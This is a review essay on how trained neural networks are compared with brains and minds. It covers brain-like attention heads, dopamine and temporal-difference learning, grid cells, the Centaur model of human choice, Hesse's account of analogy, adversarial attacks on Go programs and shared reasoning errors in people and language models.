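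While people looked at the icons, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They took the 600 milliseconds after each eye movement to an icon and averaged the signal over 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp, then across people, to get one wave for each of the eight patterns. They compared the waves with each head's responses using representational similarity analysis, which makes an 8 × 8 table from each set by comparing every pair of patterns. The correlation between the two tables was the head's brain score.

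They also measured how much each head contributed to the answer. They scrambled a problem to remove its pattern, inserted the head's average output from intact problems, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. For most models they used a faster estimate of this effect. Heads with a large effect are called *function-vector heads*. A third score measured whether a head represented the abstract pattern regardless of the words, language and form of the question.

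In 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, an attention head's brain score was almost unrelated to its contribution to the answer. The correlation averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.08. The brain score's correlation with the representation of abstract patterns averaged 0.10, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models.

The researchers then switched heads off in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads:

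| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy, averaged over models | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Heads that represent abstract patterns | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most like the brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The comparison with function-vector heads is slightly unfair, because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on the answer. Random heads are a better baseline for judging whether likeness to the brain matters. Removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so likeness was related to function, but it was a poor guide to which heads were most important.

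Pinier and colleagues found that some attention heads resemble human gaze but contribute relatively little to a model's accuracy. These *novelty heads* attend mostly to the odd one out, such as the single B in AAABAAA, where people's eyes also tended to dwell. Their attention correlated with human gaze in all 17 models. Yet removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. The resemblance to gaze is also ambiguous, because in five of the eight patterns the odd one out is also the answer. The correlation averaged 0.47 in those five patterns and 0.12 in the other three.

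The study has several limits. The 8 × 8 table contains only 28 different comparisons, all from group averages in which people with more usable recordings counted for more. The signal may reflect looking, attention or difficulty as much as reasoning. People saw icons without solved examples, while models read text. Other heads may have compensated for the ones removed, and the random heads weren't matched by layer. Pinier and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this EEG signal, not brain activity in general.

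### Training the likeness away

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion by making models less like the brain. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) and brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme. They continued to train each model to predict the words of these texts, but also changed its weights so that its internal activity predicted the scans less well.

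Further training of this kind might harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained other copies the same way but with the scans shuffled, which left no real match for the training to remove. They kept only the comparisons in which the two versions predicted words equally well but differed in how well they predicted the brain.

The models retrained to be less like the brain did worse overall on more than 200 data sets about grammar, meaning, word forms, discourse and reasoning. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with the *Harry Potter* scans and was inconsistent with the other scans, where the training had removed less of the likeness. Models trained to predict the brain better outperformed the other retrained models on all five kinds of test.

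This is evidence that the information a model uses to predict brain activity is also useful for language. It is weaker evidence that the model and the brain process language in the same way. The tests use a small classifier trained to read linguistic information from the model's activity, so they measure what the activity contains, not how the model uses it. Removing whatever predicts a reader's brain activity probably removes some information about the meanings of words, which would lower the scores even if the model and the brain processed language differently. The shuffled scans don't control for this, because training with them doesn't target that information.

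AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) started from the network instead. They looked for units that respond to language, using a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in people. Pinier and colleagues report that these units mattered for the models' performance and were more like the brain than randomly chosen units. But this doesn't show that brain-like units tend to matter, since many other units could resemble the brain without affecting performance. Pinier and colleagues see no conflict between their results and those of the other two studies, which selected different parts, changed them in different ways and tested different abilities.

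### Inferences that hold up

If a network accurately predicts the brain's response to new stimuli, its activity contains information related to that response. Controls that rule out simpler sources, such as the timing of sentences or the texture of fur, help narrow down what that information is. But accurate prediction doesn't show that the network or the brain uses the information. The novelty heads, for example, matched human gaze but contributed little to the network's answer.

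Comparing networks trained on different tasks can support a claim about why the brain has a feature, as long as the feature appears in networks trained on one task but not in untrained networks or networks trained on other tasks.

If a network and a brain recognise objects by the same intermediate step, a researcher should be able to disrupt that step in both and predict which mistakes will follow. If both then made the same unusual mistakes, and networks known to work differently did not, this would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a high prediction score on photographs.

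## Three attempts to learn about minds from trained networks

A claim that a brain and a machine work alike is easiest to test when researchers say exactly what the two share. To study minds, researchers have borrowed a learning rule from AI in work on dopamine, a training task in work on grid cells, and an entire language model in a project called Centaur.

### A learning rule for dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger released by neurons deep in the brain, which send signals to many areas involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explained the activity of these neurons with *temporal-difference learning*, a rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. The rule corrects each prediction of reward by comparing it with the prediction made a moment later. Some networks learn to predict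 their chance of winning a board game in the same way.

At each moment, the learner has a prediction V of the total reward still to come. The error in that prediction is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call δ the *reward prediction error*. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

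Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows two steps later. For simplicity, γ is 1, every prediction starts at 0, and the learner corrects each prediction by half its error. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ one step later | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
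| Third | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but with no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely. The monkeys learned to touch a lever when a light came on, which earned them a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the time the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and no signal marked the moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

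Schultz and colleagues mostly used the rule to explain existing recordings, but it also made new predictions. For example, if several cues come before a reward, the response should move to the earliest reliable one. The table also shows the error moving back from the juice to the light over several trials. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported such a gradual shift in mice in 2022. According to Medical Xpress (2022), they described it as a "long-sought link" between dopamine and the algorithm.

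The rule's inventors had based it on how animals learn. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Engineers and psychologists had developed the idea together before anyone compared it with dopamine. The match with recordings of dopamine neurons was still informative, because the rule was based on behaviour and not on those recordings.

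### Cells with high and low predictions

Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as fairly uniform, and their model combined the neurons' output into a single number. In such a model, V settles at the average reward, so a cue that always brings 5 drops of juice gets the same V as one that brings 1 or 9 drops with equal probability. An animal might want to treat the two cues differently.

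In 2017, AI researchers published a method called *distributional reinforcement learning*, which predicts the probability of each possible reward instead of just the average. It improved performance on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that the brain does something similar.

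In their proposal, different dopamine cells go with different predictions, because some cells give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. Suppose the reward is 1 or 9 with equal probability, and a cell weights good surprises three to one. Its prediction v stops changing when the upward and downward corrections balance:

3 × (9 − v) = 1 × (v − 1), so v = 7

For a cell with the opposite weighting, the balance is

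1 × (9 − v) = 3 × (v − 1), so v = 3

A cell that weights both equally settles at the average, 5. If the reward were 3 or 7 instead, the three cells would settle at 6, 4 and 5, and if it were always 5, they would all settle at 5. The spread of the cells' predictions therefore reflects the spread of the rewards.

When rewards vary in size, a medium-sized reward should lower the activity of cells that predict large rewards and raise the activity of cells that predict small ones. Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice. In one mouse, a drop of 5 microlitres made some of the 16 recorded cells fire significantly more than usual and others significantly less. In another task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some cells responded to the 50% smell much as they did to the 90% smell, while others responded as if the chance were closer to 10%.

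*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists the main results. The cells differed in how strongly they weighted good and bad surprises and in their *reversal points*, the reward sizes at which their responses change from negative to positive. These two properties were correlated, and the researchers used them together to reconstruct the distribution of rewards the mice had received.

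The correlation is the most convincing result, because simpler explanations don't predict it. Random noise could make cells look different, but then a cell's reversal point in one half of the trials wouldn't match the one in the other half. A constant bias in each cell would produce a match, but when Dabney and colleagues simulated this, cells that gave more weight to good surprises had lower reversal points, the opposite of what they found in the mice. The recordings came from earlier experiments in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, so the researchers had not collected them to support this hypothesis, which came from AI research.

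Several groups have since looked for the same code elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that the account also fits single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, an area near the front of the brain. The comparison is less direct because many neurons there fire more than usual after any reward cue, even when the cue predicts the smallest reward. The researchers therefore measured each neuron's reversal point relative to its average response rather than its resting activity.

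Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, recorded neurons in the mouse striatum, a major target of dopamine. When smells predicted the same average reward but different amounts of variation, the neurons' activity reflected the variation as well as the average. Removing the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variation but not about the average. Of two types of neuron, one mainly represented the high end of the range of rewards and the other mainly represented the low end. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, so as a group they carry information about when a reward will come as well as how big it will be.

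How the brain produces this variety is less clear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding* points out that Dabney and colleagues didn't explain where the different weightings come from, and suggests that each cell scales its response to reward slightly differently. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* simulates two ways the two types of striatal neuron could learn, either from a shared error calculated from their combined prediction or from a separate error for each type. The variety may also have other causes. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* found that dopamine signals in mice are biased in different ways in different parts of the striatum. In one part, they resembled the signals of cells that weight bad surprises more heavily, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was related to distributional learning.

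### A challenge to prediction errors

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, dispute the older idea that dopamine signals a prediction error. They propose that when something important happens, such as a reward, an animal learns by working out what usually came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

The two accounts often predict the same dopamine response, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where they differ. In one experiment, mice received sugar water at random times without a cue. As a mouse gets used to finding rewards in a place, each one should be less surprising, so prediction errors should shrink or at least not grow. But the dopamine response grew with experience. The team also did not find the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues had reported.

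*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested both accounts with new recordings. Mice learned that a smell predicted a reward, and the researchers then gave them extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the smell shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a separate cue came before them. The researchers found that temporal-difference learning could explain this pattern and the looking-back model could not.

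The formula for δ shows why. The smell brings no reward itself, so with γ at 1, the response to it is V(smell) − V(before). If V(smell) is 1 and the mouse expects nothing beforehand, the response is 1, but it falls to 0.6 if surprise rewards between trials raise V(before) to 0.4. Extra rewards that have their own cue don't raise V(before), because when that cue is absent, the mouse can tell that no extra reward is coming.

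Qian and colleagues had to choose a suitable description of how the mouse's brain divides up the time between trials, and the explanation depends on that choice. Schultz and colleagues faced the same problem in 1997. Their model needed a separate adjustable weight for each moment after a cue, and they admitted that "virtually nothing" was known about how the brain keeps a cue in mind that long. If researchers have enough freedom in how they describe the brain's timing, they can make temporal-difference learning fit results that might otherwise count against it.

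In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), who include members of Jeong's team, report a result that the standard rule doesn't predict. When rewards came ten times further apart, mice needed only about a tenth as many to learn what a cue meant. The dopamine response to the cue also developed after fewer rewards. In the standard rule, each trial corrects the prediction by the same fraction of the error, however long the wait between rewards. Someone could make that fraction depend on the wait, but the rule itself gives no reason to.

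Both sides accept the basic pattern of responses, and any successor to the prediction-error theory will have to explain it. Both have written their theories as equations, so they can work out which experiments would distinguish the theories.

### A training task for grid cells

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory in Norway discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. Many neuroscientists think the cells help with *path integration*, keeping track of your position from your own movements, as you might when you cross a dark room.

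Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to do path integration. The network received the speed and turns of a simulated rat and had to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds near one spot, and of cells that respond to the direction of the rat's head. They did not train it to develop grid cells. If grid cells appeared anyway, this would suggest that brains have them because they are a good way to keep track of position.

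About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. The researchers then built the network into an artificial agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent took shortcuts when they became available, and silencing its grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units. The grid-like patterns therefore helped the agent, unlike activity that matches a brain's but doesn't affect the task. But the patterns appeared only if the training included *dropout*, which switches off random units at each step to make a network more robust.

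*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how much the appearance of grid-like activity depends on how a network is built and trained. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to do path integration, varying the architecture, the training settings and the form of the output. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like activity, even counting networks with a single grid-like unit. Training a network to do path integration is therefore not enough to produce grid cells.

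Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the simulated place cells. Grids appeared reliably when each place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring where it was less active than the background. Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells are not known to have this shape. The width of the peak, which the researchers choose, also determined the spacing of the grid. Real animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, and these networks didn't reproduce them.

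In 2019, Ben Sorscher and colleagues had already published a mathematical theory of why these choices matter. Place cells with a peak and a ring vary most strongly at one spacing, so a network can reproduce them efficiently with units whose activity rises and falls in waves at that spacing. If the units' activity can't go below zero, the most efficient pattern combines three sets of waves at 60° to one another. The points where all three sets peak form a triangular grid, like the places where a grid cell fires.

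In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues use this theory to argue that grid cells are not as fragile as Schaeffer and colleagues claimed. Much of the large search covered settings where the theory already predicted no grids, so the failures there are weak evidence that grid cells are fragile.

The reply helps explain why grids appear, but it doesn't restore the original inference. If grids need a particular kind of place cell and units whose activity can't go below zero, then the network explains why brains have grid cells only if brains meet those conditions too. Researchers would have to study real place cells to find out, because they can't learn this by training more networks. It was also easy to choose the network's settings with the answer in mind, because neuroscientists had known what grid cells look like since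 2005.

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues later removed the simulated place cells and instead trained networks to meet requirements taken from theories of what a grid code is good for. For example, different places should produce clearly different activity, and the same place should produce the same activity whichever route leads to it. These networks developed several groups of grid cells with different spacings. The assumptions here are part of a stated theory rather than details of the simulation, so critics can examine them one by one.

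### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Most psychological theories cover one kind of behaviour, such as choosing between gambles or remembering a list. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model built to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words.

The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, so it began with everything Llama had learned from text. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training scored only the predictions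 of people's choices, not of the surrounding text.

The researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option a person chose, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Guessing between two options gives −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the option the person chose. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and a set of established psychological models scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

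The comparison may favour Centaur slightly, because each psychological model used the same settings for every participant, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices.

Centaur also did well on experiments that were missing from its training data:

- Many of the experiments on learning tell people that they are flying spaceships to planets in search of treasure. In a version with magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and a psychological model 0.61.
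- Psych-101 contains experiments in which people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards, but none with exactly three. In a version with three, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and a psychological model 0.98. The psychological model was at a disadvantage, because its settings came from the version with two options.

In another test, Centaur played through some experiments by itself, so each choice affected what it saw next. Its results varied much like those of a group of people, including people who learn in different ways. The researchers also gave it a task in which participants had predicted the choices of either another person or an artificial player. Like the participants, Centaur was better at predicting people. It predicted 64% of their choices correctly, compared with 35% of the artificial player's.

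Finally, they compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the learning task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. In a second set of scans, from people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny and not statistically significant for any single layer.

### Whether Centaur is a model of the mind

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Centaur has no mechanism that explains how people choose, and the same method could fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. Predicting people's choices therefore doesn't show that Centaur works as a human mind does. Centaur predicted the artificial player poorly, but this doesn't answer the objection, because Centaur had been trained only on human choices.

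In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how human-like Centaur's workings are, using a set of tests they call LAPITHS. They chose the learning task with spaceships, in which a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually goes to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. After landing, the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure. A player who finds treasure after a rocket goes to the less likely planet should pick the other rocket next time, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. A player who simply repeats whatever worked would pick the same rocket again.

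Da Pelo and colleagues drew on theories of human learning, which require a learner in this task to update its estimates after each result, use its knowledge of where the rockets usually go, and remember what it has done, within the limits of human memory. They gave Centaur credit only for remembering, since its weights don't change during the task and it has no built-in calculation of where the rockets lead. They combined this with scores for the range of its abilities and for how well its behaviour matches people's, which gave Centaur 0.42 out of 1. When they varied the importance of each part, the result ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

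This part of the criticism is less rigorous than its formulas make it look, because Da Pelo and colleagues based the scores on Centaur's architecture and training and didn't check its activity for the calculations they say it lacks. A trained network may contain procedures that nobody built into it, such as addition by rotation. Centaur can also use earlier results that appear in its input, so it might keep something like updated estimates in its activity even though its weights are fixed. Only examining that activity could settle whether the calculations are missing.

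The researchers also tested whether Centaur's special training was necessary. They gave five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file describing how rewards work in the task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, which is worse than Centaur's 0.51 on the version with magic carpets but better than the psychological model. These scores depended heavily on what was in the file. When the researchers removed the information about the current trial's reward, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The researchers advise against a strict comparison with Centaur because they estimated these models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model.

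Other critics asked whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task. People usually act differently when their instructions change. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, and in another test replaced them with an instruction to give the same answer every time. Centaur still largely predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2025) removed everything except the participant's earlier choices, and Centaur kept most of its accuracy. Many people repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can do fairly well by continuing the pattern.

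### Smaller models and the use of task information

Oh and Gobet (2026) report the latest and most thorough tests in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller language models, each with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101.

For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. The extra training improved the score of one model with 600 million weights from 0.73 to 0.53, while using a model more than 20 times as large improved it by only another 0.02. With enough adjustable weights added in training, the small model matched the researchers' own copy of Centaur. (They averaged over a different selection of tasks, so these scores aren't comparable with the original 0.44.)

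Size mattered much more for unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 such experiments from Psych-201, a newer and larger collection. Eight models whose scores had differed by less than 0.03 on familiar experiments now scored from 0.79 to 1.03. Only 3 of the 14 models trained on psychology experiments did better than the best model without that training. Much of what the models learned therefore seems specific to the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

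Oh and Gobet then removed parts of the description in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left:

share left = (guessing score − score with parts removed) / (guessing score − full score)

Suppose a model scores 0.49 on a two-option task where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. If its score rises to 0.53 when the instructions are removed, it keeps 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%, of its advantage over guessing. A share below zero means the model does worse than guessing.

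| What the model receives | Average share left |
|---|---|
| Full description | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Same layout, but vague words in place of what the person saw and the results | −12% |
| Only a list of possible answers and the person's earlier choices | −26% |

The first row after the full description confirms Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions contribute little. But the models did worse without information about what the person had seen and what had happened after each choice, so on average they weren't just continuing a pattern of choices. Xie and Zhu's result still holds for the two tasks in their study that Oh and Gobet also tested. Some of the drop in performance may have come from the altered descriptions being unlike any in the models' training data. A model that only lacked information could fall back on guessing, but these models did worse than guessing.

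The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects. The order of these trials doesn't matter, and shuffling them barely affected the trained models' predictions. In another experiment, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Shuffling these trials changed the predictions, as it should, because each offer depends on the previous answer.

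Oh and Gobet don't claim that this makes the models into theories of the mind. They write that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated", but defend them as a way to estimate the noise ceiling, which here means how predictable people's choices are in a given experiment. If a psychological theory predicts choices much worse than the language model does, the theory must be missing something. The estimate is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

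Binz and colleagues had shown how researchers can use such a gap. In an existing study with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had recommended each one. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people were choosing. One possible strategy in its output was to pick the product with more recommendations and follow the most reliable expert only if there was a tie.

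The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with a score that penalises adjustable numbers, where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people chose the product with *fewer* recommendations because a more reliable expert supported it. The researchers therefore changed the formula so that people weigh the number of recommendations and the experts' reliability together, instead of using reliability only to break ties. The new formula, which people can read, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

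This is the best evidence that Centaur can help psychologists, but it isn't a clean test, because the researchers improved the formula using the same choices they then scored it on. The formula still needs to be tested on the choices of new participants.

### A rule, a task and a finished network

The three projects relied to different degrees on the features of a network that training leaves unspecified. Temporal-difference learning and its distributional version are rules that people wrote. They predict when a dopamine cell should fire more or less, and those predictions would be just as testable if no network had ever been trained with the rules. The success of the dopamine research therefore doesn't depend on whether trained networks work like brains internally.

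The grid-cell researchers relied on what developed inside their networks, but the task they borrowed left many details open, and those details determined the result. Centaur's creators started with a trained network and kept nearly all of its weights, so even Centaur's successful predictions don't identify a particular mechanism to look for in people.

The most useful step in both projects was to state something about a network explicitly. Sorscher and colleagues worked out which conditions produce grids, and Binz and colleagues wrote a formula for how people weigh experts. Neither statement has yet been tested in the way the distributional theory was. That theory came from AI and correctly predicted an unexpected pattern in recordings that nobody had used to develop it. Physiologists could measure whether real place cells have the ring of reduced activity, and psychologists could give new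 participants products that the two versions of the formula rank differently.

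## How far analogies between machine and human intelligence reach

Someone who sees a machine and a person give the same answer, or make the same mistake, may conclude by analogy that the two are also alike in ways nobody has checked. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out when such arguments are reasonable.

### Hesse's account of analogy

Hesse compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and she calls such shared features the *positive analogy*. Balls have colours and molecules don't, so colour belongs to the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains the features that nobody has yet sorted into either group, and a model is useful mainly for predictions about them.

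An analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features, however many there are, are connected to the predicted one, usually as cause and effect. Billiard balls push on the side of the table when they hit it, and faster balls push harder. Molecules also move and hit things, so it is reasonable to predict that a gas pushes on its container, and pushes harder when its molecules speed up. The analogy doesn't support a prediction when only one side has the cause. A rolling ball slows down because it rubs against the table's cloth, but gas molecules have no cloth to rub against, so the comparison gives no reason to expect them to slow down.

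Inferences from human abilities to machine abilities often fail because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A person who could beat Garry Kasparov at chess could also talk about the game, but Deep Blue beat him and couldn't. People who learn chess can talk about it because they grew up among people who talk, which Deep Blue did not.

### Puzzles that machines could not solve

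People often take a machine's failure at a task as a sign that it lacks a human ability altogether. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, seemed to provide a clear example. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), who created the puzzles, kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In May 2025 they reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 3.0%.

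In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 92.5%. The gap had almost closed in 14 months, whereas a difference in kind would have persisted as scale and training changed. The earlier low score therefore reflected the limits of the models of 2025, not of trained networks in general.

The high score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol solves the puzzles as people do. Developers knew about the test and could train their models on similar puzzles, while most people who try it have never seen one. We don't yet know whether the model and a person find the rule in the same way, so this is still part of the neutral analogy.

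### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Success can also mislead people into assuming that a program understands everything a skilled human does. By 2023, programs for the board game Go had been stronger than any human player for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat one of them, KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but it otherwise played so badly that a human amateur could beat it.

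In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo rated its position as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other strong programs.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it on repeated rounds of new attacks, and using a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

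People who are good at Go also notice when a ring of stones is surrounded, because both skills depend on knowing when a group is in danger. The Go program KataGo evidently had a way of evaluating danger that worked in almost every normal game but failed for rings. Its victories were good evidence that it would win more normal games, but much weaker evidence that it had the human concept of a group in danger.

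### Errors predicted from the training task

An analogy is more reliable when researchers know what causes the feature they want to predict. One known cause of language models' behavior is the task of predicting text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models would make more errors when a task is rare in ordinary text, or when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if neither should matter.

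One test of GPT-4 used a simple code that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With 13 places, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding steps are the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A rule of probability explains why:

probability of an answer, given the code ∝ probability of the code, given the answer × probability of the answer

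The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For a perfect decoder, only one message fits the code, so it doesn't matter how common that message is. But suppose a model decodes imprecisely, so that the letters fit the right message only 10 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong message is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the model will give it 10 times the probability of the right one.

Later in 2024, the same group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, and it wrote fewer intermediate steps to reach the likely ones. Training for reasoning therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. Newer models may make too few mistakes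 on these tasks for the pattern to be visible.

People also misread unusual sentences as more familiar ones, so the same formula may describe human behavior in some situations. This doesn't mean people share GPT-4's other errors, such as its trouble counting to 29.

### Everyday reasoning in people and language models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and language models make many errors for the same reason. They gave 142 people and 46 models short stories with a missing word and two possible answers. One story reads: "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The painting is still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location.

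People chose the correct answer only 71% of the time. Both people and models did better when the story mentioned a distant city instead of a painting, though this detail doesn't change the correct answer. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of 11 question categories and two formats, its results correlated with people's at 0.89.

The researchers also tested whether people were just careless. They gave a second group of 70 people the questions and, later in the session, asked again the ones each person had got wrong. People tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote down reasons for them.

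Small changes in wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people match the whole situation to familiar patterns instead of applying an abstract rule about heat. But people expect a story to mention a stove for a reason, so they may have assumed that Ali was heating the stew. The researchers accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, and some answers counted as errors may be sensible readings of an odd story.

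The researchers examined the models' attention heads to find out what causes the models' answers. For each story, they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South", and three that did not, such as one that replaced the painting with a mountain. While a model read the original story, they replaced one head's activity with the same head's activity from a variant and measured how much this reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

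Suppose the lead is 4. If a head's activity from the mountain variant cuts it to 1, and its activity from the "South" variant cuts it to 3, the head has a content score of 3 and an abstraction score of 1. The researchers called it content-sensitive if the first score was higher. (They estimated these effects with a faster method in order to cover more models.)

They then switched off more and more heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the same number of random heads had a smaller effect, and switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had the smallest. The pattern was the same when they combined the results of 15 models.

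This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help produce the humanlike pattern in the models. It is less clear that these heads have a special connection with human reasoning. Removing them also lowered the models' accuracy more than removing random heads did, so some of the lost likeness to humans may come from general damage. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later layers, and the researchers didn't choose the random heads from the same layers.

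The paper's subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms", but the researchers could examine the internal workings of only the models. Their evidence about people is entirely behavioural, so whether people share the models' mechanism remains part of the neutral analogy, the possible similarities that have been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Simple statistics of the wording did not fully explain the match between models and people, but models trained on human writing could still have learned human habits without learning the process that produces them.

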